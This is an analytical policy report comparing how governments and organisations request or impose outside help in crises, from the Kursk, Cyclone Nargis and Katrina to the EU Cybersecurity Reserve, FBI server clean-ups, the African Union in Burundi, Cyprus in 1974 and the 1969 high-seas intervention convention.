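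A note by one of the officers, Dmitri Kolesnikov, showed that 23 men had survived the explosions and gathered in the stern. Russian prosecutors later concluded that they died within about eight hours, after an oxygen-producing chemical touched water and caused a flash fire. Others think some lived for two or three days, partly because rescuers reported hearing taps from the hull. The prosecutors attributed the sounds to other sources.

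A faster request would almost certainly not have saved the men. The divers opened the hatch about five days after Russia accepted help. If Russia had asked at the moment of the explosions and the helpers had moved just as fast, the hatch would have opened on about 17 August, too late even if some men had lived for three days. The helpers might also have taken longer, because Britain had in fact started moving its rescue submarine before Russia accepted. According to the prosecutors, the men died before the fleet declared an emergency.

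The delay was still a bad decision, because on 14 August nobody knew that the men were dead. Russia had several reasons for delaying, and they are hard to separate. The Kursk carried modern weapons that the navy did not want NATO divers to see. Some Russian officers also blamed a collision with a foreign submarine, which would have made suspects of the countries most likely to help. Officials said that the navy had everything it needed, which may have been pride or an honest mistake, but years of budget cuts had left the fleet with old rescue craft and without the deep-sea divers it needed.

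Russia acted differently in August 2005, when a small submarine with seven men aboard got caught in cables and nets off Kamchatka. It asked for foreign help within about a day, and a British team used a remotely operated robot to cut the vessel free about three days after it got stuck. All seven men survived. The memory of the Kursk five years earlier probably made the request easier, since another refusal would have been very embarrassing. Asking early could also make a difference because the men had enough air to wait for the robot.

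### Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar's Irrawaddy delta on the night of 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government said it would accept supplies, but it held up visas for foreign relief workers and kept most of those it admitted out of the delta. American, British and French warships waited offshore with helicopters that could have reached villages cut off by the flood. The government never let them in, and the American ships left in early June.

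The generals mainly feared intrusion. Western governments had imposed sanctions on them and openly wanted them gone, and some were now offering to land military helicopters. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested that the Security Council authorise aid without the government's consent, under a doctrine meant for atrocities. Other states rejected the idea, but his suggestion can't have reassured the generals. They also went ahead with a referendum on a new constitution in most of the country on 10 May, and didn't want foreigners to witness it.

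On 19 May, the foreign ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states to which Myanmar belongs, agreed to coordinate the foreign help themselves, which gave Myanmar a way to accept it. Four days later the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, met Myanmar's leader, Than Shwe, who agreed to admit relief workers of any nationality. The government had refused similar help from countries it distrusted, so the helper's identity seems to have mattered more than the kind of help.

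The three weeks of obstruction prolonged the survivors' misery and surely cost some lives. But most of the victims drowned on the first night, and the large second wave of deaths that relief agencies feared did not come. The refusal therefore did not cause most of the 138,000 deaths, although some critics at the time came close to saying it did.

### Hurricane Katrina

Louisiana asked for federal help before Hurricane Katrina struck. Governor Kathleen Blanco requested a federal emergency declaration on 27 August 2005, two days before landfall, and President George W. Bush approved it the same day. On 29 August, as New Orleans flooded, she told him that she needed everything he had. Thousands of people still waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre, many without enough food or water. The US National Hurricane Center now puts the storm's death toll at 1,392.

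Under the normal procedure, local officials were supposed to find out what they lacked and tell the state, which would pass the list to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The flood had knocked out telephones, radios and offices, so many officials could not find out what they lacked or tell anyone. A request for everything was accurate but did little to help a supply officer decide what to send. The federal response plan had an annex for catastrophes that let agencies send help without waiting for detailed requests, but the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, did not invoke it.

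The White House then proposed putting the Louisiana National Guard and the federal troops under a single officer who would answer to the president. Blanco had asked for more troops days earlier, but she refused to give up control of the Guard in exchange for them.

More than a hundred countries and organisations offered help, but these offers met similar confusion because the United States was used to giving disaster aid and had no working procedure for receiving it. It did not ask the EU and NATO for supplies until the weekend after landfall. Britain sent military ration packs, many of which ended up in an Arkansas warehouse because American rules banned British beef. The US government also never took up Cuba's offer of some 1,500 doctors, apparently more for political than procedural reasons.

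### Different reasons need different remedies

| Reason for delay | How outsiders might recognise it | Clearest case | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Officials insist they can cope while their own attempts fail | Kursk | Routine exchanges of help, and a private way to ask |
| Secrecy | Late or false statements; no outsiders near the site | Kursk | Confidentiality terms, and helpers who see only what they must |
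| Fear of intrusion | The government takes goods but keeps foreign staff out | Nargis | A helper that the government trusts |
| Lost capacity | No damage reports, or requests too vague to act on | Katrina | Help that can start without a detailed request |
| Unclear procedure | Willing parties argue about forms, customs or command | Katrina | Named officials and terms agreed in advance |

The reasons for asking late often occur together, and a government that is hiding something will usually give a more respectable explanation. Trying to tell them apart is still worthwhile because the wrong remedy can do harm. Unrequested shipments would have helped New Orleans, for example, but warships near the Irrawaddy delta probably made the generals more suspicious.

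Some of these remedies already exist. The nuclear assistance convention requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed help. After the Kursk sank, NATO and other navies set up an office that tracks which rescue vessels are available worldwide and helps coordinate them. These measures make it easier for a hesitant government to ask for help, but they would not persuade one determined to hide an accident.

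### The American remedy: help without a specific request

Congress dealt with lost capacity in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President Bush signed in October 2006. The act lets the president send accelerated federal help without a specific request when necessary to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. Federal officials must promptly notify and coordinate with the state as far as practicable, but they may not let this slow the deployment.

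The power applies only after the president has declared an emergency or a major disaster, and the governor normally has to ask for that declaration. The law therefore replaces many requests with one. A state can ask before a hurricane arrives, while its telephones still work, and FEMA can then send water and generators without waiting for local officials to list what they need. Blanco had obtained such a declaration on 27 August, so under the new rule FEMA could have sent help before she itemised what Louisiana needed.

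The remedy suits a federation, where the state has already accepted the authority of the national government that is helping it. It would be much harder to apply between countries, where the affected government may fear the helper. Even in the United States, governors objected strongly to another 2006 law that widened the president's power to use troops at home after a disaster, and Congress repealed it in 2008.

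### A duty to ask for help

The International Law Commission tried a different remedy for disaster relief between countries. It put the topic on its agenda in 2007, and according to the United Nations, the work led, after eight reports, to 18 draft articles in 2016. Under these articles, the affected state keeps the leading role in directing and supervising relief, as it does under the nuclear convention, and outside help still requires its consent.

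The articles limit that choice in two ways. Article 11 requires a state to seek help to the extent that a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity", though the state may choose whom to ask, including other states and the UN. Article 13 forbids it to withhold consent arbitrarily and requires it to answer offers in good time whenever possible. A refusal is not arbitrary if the state can cope by itself or has already accepted enough help elsewhere. According to the commission's commentary, it is easier to infer that a refusal is arbitrary when the state gives no reasons.

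Myanmar's conduct in May 2008 is the clearest example of what the articles would prohibit. The government kept out people who could have reached large parts of the delta that it could not reach itself. It could have argued that it had accepted supplies and preferred its neighbours' help. That would have been a fair defence after 19 May but a weak one before then.

The articles fit the other two cases less well. A sunken submarine with 118 men aboard would probably fall outside the commission's definition of a disaster, which requires serious disruption to the functioning of society. In Katrina, the articles would have governed the federal government's response to foreign governments, but the worst failures occurred between the federal government and Louisiana, and a duty to ask could not have restored the telephones in New Orleans.

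The articles also don't say who decides that a state has exceeded its capacity, or what happens if it refuses help anyway. Outsiders may not enter without consent, even if the refusal is clearly arbitrary. I think the duty could still be useful, though critics might call it empty, because a neighbour or the UN could ask for a decision and reasons, and a reluctant government could tell its own hardliners that the law required it to accept. Countries that fear interference worry instead that a legal finding of arbitrary refusal would become the first step towards intervention.

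### Where the treaty talks stand

For eight years governments discussed the articles without deciding what to do with them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly resolved to turn them into a binding treaty by the end of 2027. More than 25 governments and groups proposed amendments, according to *Towards a Legally Binding Convention on the Protection of Persons* (2026) by WEDO, a women's environmental organisation. A working group met in April 2026 to combine the draft articles and the proposals into a single text. That text is a starting point for negotiation, so the duty to seek help and the ban on arbitrary refusal could still change or disappear.

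The General Assembly had scheduled the treaty conference for 25 January to 12 February 2027 in Manila, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The United Nations has since announced that the conference will not be held in Manila and that it is considering a new location. A preparatory committee was due to meet from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to settle the rules of procedure and decide which outside groups may attend, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The General Assembly's legal committee is scheduled to meet on the subject again on 13 and 14 October.

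Langrand (2026) reports that states still disagree about how the treaty should treat sovereignty and human rights, and the two limits on refusing help involve both. Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific needs disaster displacement included in treaty* (2026) criticizes the draft for mentioning people driven from their homes only in its definition of a disaster, and objects that some proposals would delete even that mention.

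Even a strong treaty would bind only the states that join it. The governments most likely to turn away relief workers have the least reason to accept a duty to admit them, although some may join to get the cooperation it promises. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a firm duty that these governments reject and a weaker one that they accept but can easily evade.

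## How does help on request work in cyber incidents?

A government may not know for months that an intruder is inside its computers, whereas it soon knows when a cyclone has struck. American agencies found that Iranian state hackers had access to an Albanian government network for about 14 months before they began destroying data in July 2022. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reported that in 57 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, the victim first learned of the break-in from someone outside.

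The harm can also spread quickly. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware travelled from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world within hours. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage. Many of the disabled computers belonged to private firms, so a government that invites foreign engineers to help with such an attack still needs the firms to let them in.

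AI incidents are likely to share these features, so cyber incidents are a closer comparison than floods or reactor accidents. But a company can often shut down its own AI system, while a hacked ministry has no such control over its attackers.

### Asking the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for help

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a pool of private security companies under contract to help with serious incidents. Its rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Cyber Solidarity Act.

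Only a country's cyber crisis authority or national incident response team can ask the Reserve to help a hospital or power company under attack, and it has to ask through a single national contact point. CERT-EU, the EU's own response team, asks on behalf of EU institutions. Non-EU countries may ask if they have joined the EU's Digital Europe funding programme on terms that cover the Reserve.

National authorities often learn of an attack because another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires companies in critical sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The company can neither block a request to the Reserve nor require the authority to make one. The authority signs an agreement with the security firm, and the company may also be a party to it. In practice, though, the security firm can do little without the people who run the company's network.

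A request must describe the affected organisation, the likely impact and any risk of spillover to other countries. It must also explain what service the authority wants, how the authority will use that service, what steps it has already taken and, where relevant, what other support is available. The Reserve only supplements national efforts, so a country that has taken no steps of its own does not qualify.

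ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assesses requests from member states and EU institutions and must answer within 48 hours. Suppose a company takes its full 24 hours to report an attack, its government asks for help at once, and ENISA takes the full 48 hours. The answer arrives three days after the company noticed the attack, before the responders have started work. That is too late to stop an attack like NotPetya, but soon enough to help rebuild the damaged systems.

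If several requests arrive together, ENISA and the Commission rank them by the severity of the incident, the type of organisation, the potential impact, the risk of spillover and the requester's own efforts. If a large port and a food wholesaler both needed help, the port would probably come first, because it is an essential entity under EU law and its closure would disrupt neighbouring countries. But the regulation doesn't weight the criteria, so officials have to use their judgement. If requests rank equally, those from member states take priority over those from other users.

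The security firms must have done similar work for national authorities or critical sectors and be able to start at short notice. They must also protect confidential information and have security clearance where a member state requires it. A firm under non-EU control can take part only if there is a real risk that EU-controlled firms can't supply what the Reserve needs, and if the security risk is proportionate. This condition matters because many of the best-known incident response firms are American. If a firm's work damages a third party, the Commission, ENISA and the requesting authority are not contractually liable.

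For non-EU countries, the EU makes much of the political decision before an incident. The Commission checks at least once a year whether the country has prepared adequately and whether helping it fits EU policy. The Council, which represents the member governments, can then authorise support for up to a year at a time. When an attack comes, the country still makes a new request, and the Commission assesses it. Armenia's allies in the CSTO, by contrast, had to settle their political differences after Armenia asked for help. The EU's arrangement should be quicker, although the Council can withdraw its authorisation at any time.

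### What has the Reserve done so far?

There is little public information about the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. In August 2025, the European Commission agreed to have ENISA run the Reserve, with €36 million in funding, according to the Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). In July, Playtech's *UE trimite ajutor Moldovei pentru a se apăra de atacurile cibernetice*, a Romanian article drawing on Politico, reported that Moldova could become the first country to receive the Reserve's help, before its parliamentary election that September.

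By May 2026 Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited from the Reserve, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. ENISA told her news agency that it could not disclose the services or their users, so there is no public count of activations, and it is unclear whether Moldova got help with an actual attack or only with preparation. *5 Cyber Developments From Europe and Ukraine You Might Have Missed* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls an EU exercise in June 2026 the Reserve's first operational test, which suggests that any earlier use was modest.

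Ukraine gained access to EU cyber support on 15 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Being allowed to ask for help does not yet show how quickly it would come.

Moldova had an obvious reason to ask for help in October 2026. Between 19 and 23 October, attackers stole about 750,000 records from government systems in a country of some 2.4 million people, ČT24's *V Moldavsku se po rozsáhlém kyberútoku sejde Národní bezpečnostní rada* reported. Two weeks later, PRO TV Chișinău's *Wi-Fi gratuit în cel puțin 30 de localități și infrastructură digitală securizată* put the number of people affected at 450,000. The prime minister, Vasile Tofan, told Euronews (2026) that he suspected a foreign state.

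President Maia Sandu called for shared access to defensive tools and expertise, according to UA.News' *Maia Sandu Convenes Moldova's Security Council in Response to a Large-Scale Cyberattack*. The press coverage does not mention a request to the Reserve, but given ENISA's secrecy, this is weak evidence that Moldova made none. Moldova may also have needed renewed authorisation from the Council before it could ask.

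The Reserve's budget of €36 million over three years buys a limited number of experts, and a fast-spreading attack could bring requests from many countries on the same day. This is a better reason for concern than ComplexDiscovery's objection that the budget is small beside the cost of an attack like NotPetya. That comparison is a little unfair because the Reserve pays for responders and does not compensate victims. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the EU can convert unused response services into preventive ones.

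### Teams that enter by invitation

Some EU governments also lend one another their own experts through the Cyber Rapid Response Teams. Lithuania coordinates this project within Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the EU's framework for joint defence projects. The European Defence Agency's notice *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022) reports that the teams' first operational activation was in February 2022, after Ukraine asked for help. Russia launched its full-scale invasion the same week, so the request left very little time for preventive work.

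Twelve countries now take part, with a team of 20 to 22 experts, according to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)* (2025). The leaflet lists three missions to Moldova, one to an EU training mission in Mozambique and one in Lithuania during the 2024 European elections. The largest mission so far supported Armenia during its parliamentary election and ended on 10 June 2026, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *ES Kiberreaģēšanas vienība noslēdz operāciju Armēnijas Republikas kiberdrošības atbalstam*. Including the one for Ukraine, there have been at least seven activations.

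Most of these missions looked for weaknesses or watched over an election whose date was known in advance. They show that governments will let foreign experts into official networks, but they provide little evidence of how the teams would cope with a surprise attack. PESCO claims that the teams have successfully responded to incidents but doesn't say which ones.

Even a planned visit can take months to arrange. Armenia appealed to the EU in November 2025 for help against foreign interference in its election, and the EU sent an assessment mission in January. It then planned to send a separate team to deal with disinformation and cyber threats in late March or early April, according to RFE/RL's *EU To Send Hybrid Rapid Response Team To Armenia Ahead Of Elections*. Armenia's opposition called the deployment interference in domestic politics, and Russia criticised it too. Armenian officials replied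 that the help was meant to ensure the election was conducted properly. A government's invitation evidently doesn't stop opponents from objecting if they think the help will keep that government in power.

The United States calls its missions of this kind "hunt forward". At a partner government's invitation, a team from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber branch, searches the partner's networks for intruders alongside local staff. The host learns what is on its systems, and the Americans get an early look at tools that hackers may later use against the United States. However, the host must trust a foreign military with access to sensitive systems.

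The number of missions has grown quickly. MeriTalk reported that Cyber Command deployed teams about five times in 2018, and SecurityWeek reported that it had completed 28 operations by May 2022 and 55 by late 2023. In the latest official count, the command's head told the Senate in April 2026 that teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen missions in 2025 (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

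Evidence about results is much weaker. Rudd says the missions often lead to the public release of malware samples, which help defenders elsewhere, and SecurityWeek reports an earlier commander's figure of more than 90 samples. The sample count measures the teams' activity, not how many intruders they expelled, how many later came back, or what harm the hosts avoided. Governments keep inviting the teams, which suggests they find the missions worthwhile, although some may value the relationship with Washington as much as the search itself.

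### Costa Rica and Albania, 2022

Two governments asked for help after attacks that everyone could see.

| Stage | Costa Rica | Albania |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders get in | About 11 April 2022 | About May 2021 |
| Visible attack | 17–18 April: ransomware hits the finance ministry, which shuts down tax and customs systems | 15 July 2022: attackers destroy data, and the government takes online services down |
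| Request and first help | Within days, from the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft | Shortly afterwards, from Microsoft; American government experts also come |
| Next attack | 31 May: another gang hits the social security fund, which runs public hospitals | September: attackers hit the border police's computer system |
| Later support | March 2023: the United States announces $25 million for cyber defence | A hunt forward mission, which Cyber Command announces in March 2023 |

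Both governments asked for help quickly, so most of the delay was in noticing the intrusion. In Costa Rica, members of the Conti gang had been inside the ministry's network for about a week before the damage became visible. If officials had found them on the second day, outside experts could perhaps have removed them before they locked the ministry's files. By the time Costa Rica asked for help, the main job was recovery, and the tax and customs systems did not come back online until June.

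The Albanian government had far longer to discover the intruders, but it too asked for help only after the destruction. On 7 September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran, and the White House said that American experts had been in the country for weeks. The attack on the border police came only days later. Help from capable allies did not prevent this second attack, though the attack might have been worse without it.

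Both governments could also ask for help relatively easily. Their public services had visibly failed, so staying silent would have protected little, and they were on good terms with the helpers. A company that discovers a theft of customer data that nobody else has noticed has much more to lose by telling anyone. Albania also kept its request modest. It considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but decided against it, and its allies could send technicians without first deciding whether the attack was an act of war.

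Costa Rica received technical help before it had settled its political response. Foreign helpers were already involved when its new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, about three weeks after the attack. This was sensible, because engineers can start restoring a tax system while ministers are still debating who attacked it and how to respond.

### When officials act without the owner's request

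Many owners never ask for help because they don't know their systems are infected, or can't clean them up. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email program, to install backdoors on thousands of servers. Microsoft published fixes and a warning on 2 March. Many owners cleaned up their servers, but hundreds of backdoors remained in the United States at the end of the month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*.

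The FBI then obtained a warrant to enter the servers remotely, copy one hacking group's backdoors as evidence and delete them. *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes access without the owner's knowledge as apparently novel. The FBI has since used this kind of access again. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed Chinese malware from about 4,200 American computers, also with warrants.

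In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed *active cyber defence* legislation, which the government is phasing in until 2027. It gives officials broader powers to analyse some communications data for signs of an attack and to disable servers that attackers are using, even if the servers are abroad.

| Question | FBI, April 2021 | Japan's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| What may officials do? | Copy and delete specified backdoors on servers in the United States | Analyse certain cross-border communications data; enter and disable attacking servers |
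| Who authorises it? | A federal magistrate, by warrant | An independent commission, normally in advance; the prime minister must also order action by the armed forces |
| How do owners find out? | By an FBI email after the removal, or through their internet provider | Police may order a server's administrator to act, or step in themselves |
| What about a foreign host state? | None was involved | Officials must consult Japan's foreign minister, but the host need not consent |

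The authorisation in the American case was narrow. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston approved the operation under a 2016 rule that lets a single warrant cover hacked computers in many judicial districts. The FBI did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malware, so a server could still be vulnerable, or have another intruder in it, afterwards. Only the owners could finish the work, so the FBI emailed those whose addresses were public and asked internet providers to notify the others. Some owners may well have mistaken an unexpected email from the FBI for a scam.

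The Japanese powers reach further because attackers often work through other people's machines. Suppose hackers use a hijacked server at a foreign university to attack Japanese power stations. The university is also a victim and may not know it. Japanese police could disable the server after consulting Japan's foreign minister, without waiting for the university or its government to ask. If there is no time to get the commission's approval, they may act first and inform it afterwards. The prime minister can bring in the armed forces if the attack appears to be an organised foreign operation against important systems and the police need the military's special capabilities.

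Critics of the law worried about surveillance because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The government responded by excluding purely domestic traffic and the content of messages, and by having the commission supervise the collection and report to parliament. These limits protect people in Japan more than a foreign host state, which has no say in the commission's decisions. Japanese officials have argued that international law can excuse such an operation in an emergency, but another government may see it as a foreign intrusion into its networks.

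### Is acting without a request really faster?

The FBI announced its clean-up on 13 April 2021, six weeks after Microsoft's warning, whereas ENISA must answer a request for help within 48 hours. The two figures measure different things, but they show that acting without a request isn't necessarily faster, because officials still have to find the affected machines, design a safe operation and obtain authorisation. The FBI's method had the advantage of reaching owners who would probably never have asked for help.

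Part of the six-week wait was also useful. Microsoft and others released detection tools, and the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency published joint advice on 10 March. Thousands of backdoors disappeared without anyone entering a server secretly or against its owner's wishes. The FBI then had far fewer to deal with and a stronger case that voluntary action had failed. However, hackers could use the remaining backdoors during the wait, and with faster malware, waiting could have done more harm than intervening early.

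Outsiders know less about a system than its owner does. A command that is harmless on one server could interrupt a hospital's email on another, and the hospital would not know whom to call. Supporters of acting without a request can reply that the FBI's warrant covered specified files, and that an infected server may endanger people besides its owner. This is a strong argument for deleting a known backdoor but a weaker one for rebuilding a network, because an outsider would need to know which machines the hospital can't do without.

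Owners may also become less willing to report attacks if they think a report gives the police a reason to enter their systems. Public evidence on how often this happens is scarce. Hunt forward missions avoid the problem because the host decides whether to invite the team, and a good experience can lead to another invitation. But they can't help a government that distrusts the United States, and they would have been impractical for reaching hundreds of scattered email servers.

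Owners can give up some control in advance, as cloud computing customers do. Their contracts usually let the provider immediately suspend an account that threatens other customers, without waiting for a warrant or a new request. Customers agree to this, but often by accepting standard terms without reading them. A hospital would be wise to find out beforehand whether its provider could cut off access to patient records, and whom to call to restore it.

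## How do agreements that can act without a request compare?

An agreement that allows action without a request helps more victims only if outsiders are more likely to step in than the victim is to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the affected party notices 80 percent of incidents, asks for help in time in half of those, and gets effective help 70 percent of the time when it asks. A request-triggered agreement then works in 28 percent of incidents (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28).

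Now suppose outsiders may act on their own decision, do so in a share *d* of incidents, and supply equally effective help. The agreement then works in 0.7 × *d* of incidents, which exceeds the request-only agreement's 0.28 only if *d* is more than 40 percent. That threshold equals the chance that a request arrives in time (0.8 × 0.5), because the help is equally effective under both rules and its effectiveness cancels out. An incident counts toward *d* only if outsiders notice it, agree that they may act, and find someone willing to go. The calculation leaves out the times they act when they shouldn't.

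### The African Union and Burundi

The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, allows intervention with or without a request. Under Article 4(j), a member state may ask the Union to intervene to restore peace and security. Under Article 4(h), the Union may intervene without a request in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Two thirds of the Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, must agree (Wilén and Williams, 2018, *The African Union and coercive diplomacy*).

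That majority has been very hard to reach. The Union recognised that relevant crimes had occurred in Darfur and Libya but did not invoke Article 4(h) in either case. It had still not acted on the article by August 2022, according to Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022).

It came closest in Burundi. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza's campaign for a third term led to protests, a failed coup and violent repression. On 11 and 12 December, opposition fighters attacked three military sites in the capital, and government forces then went into nearby neighbourhoods and killed many young men. At least 87 people died.

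Five days later the Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council authorised a force of up to 5,000 soldiers and police to protect civilians in Burundi. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2015) gave Burundi 96 hours to accept the force. If it refused, the council would recommend that the Assembly use Article 4(h). Burundi chaired the council that month, and its delegation had to leave the room during the discussion.

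The Union's officials soon weakened the threat. On 19 December the head of its Commission, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, wrote to the United Nations that planning for the force assumed Burundi's consent. Ban (2015) passed her letter on in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*. *UN Security Council calls for stepped up mediation efforts in conflict-torn Burundi* (UN News, 2015) reported that the Council urged all Burundians to cooperate with the proposed force, but the Council did not authorise anyone to enter by force.

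Burundi's parliament unanimously rejected the mission on 21 December, and Nkurunziza said Burundians would fight it. On 29 January 2016 the African Union Peace and Security Council met again, at the level of heads of state, and decided not to send the force. Its *Communiqué* (2016) called the deployment "premature". The Union's envoy, Ibrahima Fall, said the Union had never intended to intervene by force and called the idea unimaginable.

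Wilén and Williams give several reasons for the retreat. Burundi had about 5,000 soldiers in the Union's mission in Somalia, and the Union could not easily replace them. Uganda and Kenya together already had more than 10,000 troops in Somalia, Tanzania's foreign minister opposed the force, and sending Rwandans was politically impossible. Several African presidents also did not want to set a precedent for overriding a government to protect civilians. Burundi had won another two-year term on the council the day before the council's decision.

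The Union knew about the crisis, because it had human rights observers in the capital and a fact-finding team that had just returned. It failed when the presidents had to decide whether to intervene. The International Crisis Group, in *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016), concluded that the dispute had seriously damaged the Union's credibility. That is probably right, but it doesn't mean the Union should have intervened, because a small, underfunded force facing an army prepared to resist might have started the war it was supposed to prevent.

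The Union has supported force against sitting rulers when a recognised authority wanted it. In 2008 Tanzanian and Sudanese troops removed the leader of the Comoran island of Anjouan, with the support of the national government. The Union also endorsed the West African operation that put Adama Barrow in office in The Gambia. Neither operation relied on Article 4(h).

### What the Security Council adds

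Even a vote by the Assembly might not have made an intervention in Burundi lawful. Article 53(1) of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. Wilén and Williams think Article 4(h) appears to contradict this rule. The Union's lawyers have claimed that Article 4(h) broke new legal ground. Their best argument is that every member accepted it when joining, so an intervention would rest on consent, but a government that is threatening to shoot at the troops clearly no longer consents.

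The Security Council can authorise force without the affected state's consent if it finds a threat to international peace. That takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council can act quickly. On 17 March 2011 it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, and Western aircraft attacked two days later. The campaign continued until Muammar Gaddafi's government fell. Russia and China said this went beyond the mandate, and both then vetoed several resolutions on Syria.

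The Council can also do far too little, even when no permanent member casts a veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, it voted to cut its peacekeeping force there to about 270. The governments concerned did not want to send soldiers, and Rwanda's government then held a seat on the Council.

In the 1990s the Council often authorised operations even where the official authorities had consented, and Corten cites Somalia, Haiti and Albania as examples. This was useful in Haiti because the elected president was in exile and the officers who had overthrown him controlled the country. A request alone would have left room to argue about who could speak for Haiti, and the Council's authorisation made that argument much less important.

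### Cyprus, 1974

The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) allowed each of its guarantors, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom, to act alone to restore the settlement in Cyprus after consulting the others, without anyone's vote. Cyprus signed the treaty and so gave some consent in advance, but the parties still disagree about what it consented to.

On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers and backed by the military government in Athens, overthrew President Makarios. Greece, one of the three guarantors, had therefore helped cause the breach. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined, although it had troops at its bases on the island. Turkish forces landed on 20 July. Within days the coup leader had resigned, the military government in Athens had collapsed, and Glafcos Clerides had become acting president under the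 Cypriot constitution.

Turkey's legal case is strongest for those first days. There had been a real breach, Turkey had consulted Britain, and the landing helped to bring down the people responsible. Its case is much weaker for the second offensive, which began on 14 August, when a constitutional officeholder was back in charge and the parties were negotiating in Geneva. The Turkish army took more than a third of the island and has stayed there for over fifty years. Turkey argues that the constitutional order had already broken down in 1963 and that Turkish Cypriots needed protection. Even if both points are true, dividing the island did not restore a treaty settlement based on a single state.

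The other disagreement is over the word "action". Cyprus Mail's *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording* points out that Article IV does not say whether it includes force. Those who think it does can argue that a guarantor needs no special right to protest or hold talks, so the clause must allow something more. Opponents can answer that "action" could mean economic pressure or similar measures, and that the UN Charter would override a treaty right to invade.

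In Cyprus, one guarantor broke the settlement, another did nothing, and the third acted within five days and kept its troops there. A unilateral right removes the wait for a request, but the outsider most willing to use it may also have the most to gain. The treaty limited the aim of any action but not its size or duration, and it named no court or other body to decide whether a guarantor had gone too far.

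### Foreign ships in distress

The 1969 convention on oil pollution gives outsiders a much narrower right. Its drafters had in mind the accident of the Torrey Canyon, a supertanker that hit a reef between Cornwall and the Scilly Isles on 18 March 1967 while carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The ship had a Bermudian owner, flew a Liberian flag, and lay outside Britain's three-mile territorial sea.

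Dutch salvage experts hired by the owner thought they could save the ship. A British minister at first ruled out destroying it and said the government had no legal responsibility for what had happened. The ship broke in two on 27 March, by which time nearly all the oil had leaked out (Rares 2017, *Ships that Changed the Law*). The next day British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. About a quarter of the bombs missed, and high tides put out the fire. The oil reached 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy.

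When a man who leased one of the affected islands claimed damages, the shipowner's lawyers blamed the British bombing for releasing most of the oil. That looks like a poor excuse, given how much oil had already escaped. But a coastal state had to consider the risk of being blamed this way before acting against someone else's ship, and nobody had written rules for such a case.

The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969) allows a coastal state to take necessary measures on the high seas if an accident creates a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution to its coast and major harm is reasonably likely. The coastal state needs no permission from the ship's owner or from the flag state, where the ship is registered. Warships and other ships on non-commercial government service are exempt.

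Before acting, the coastal state must consult the other affected states, especially the flag state. It must also notify the people and companies whose interests the measures would affect, and take account of their views. It may consult independent experts from an international list. In cases of extreme urgency, it can skip the consultation and notice, but it must report its measures without delay to those concerned and to the head of what is now the International Maritime Organization.

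The measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage and must stop once they have achieved their aim. Three things count in judging this:

- how much damage is likely if the state does nothing, and how probable it is;
- how likely the measures are to work;
- how much damage the measures may cause themselves.

The convention gives no formula, but an invented example shows how these factors interact. Suppose a drifting tanker has a 60 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage to a coast, and sinking it would destroy $20 million of property. If sinking it had a 50 percent chance of preventing the pollution, it would avoid $30 million of expected damage (0.6 × $100 million × 0.5), so the measure could be proportionate. With a 20 percent chance, it would avoid only $12 million, less than the value of the property destroyed. The state would also have to consider whether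 a tug would be enough, because measures may not go beyond what is reasonably necessary.

A state that does more than necessary must pay for the excess damage. If a $3 million tow would have worked just as well, the coastal state could owe most of the $20 million. Disputes that negotiation does not settle go to conciliation and, if that fails, to arbitration. The state that took the measures can't insist that the owner first try that state's national courts.

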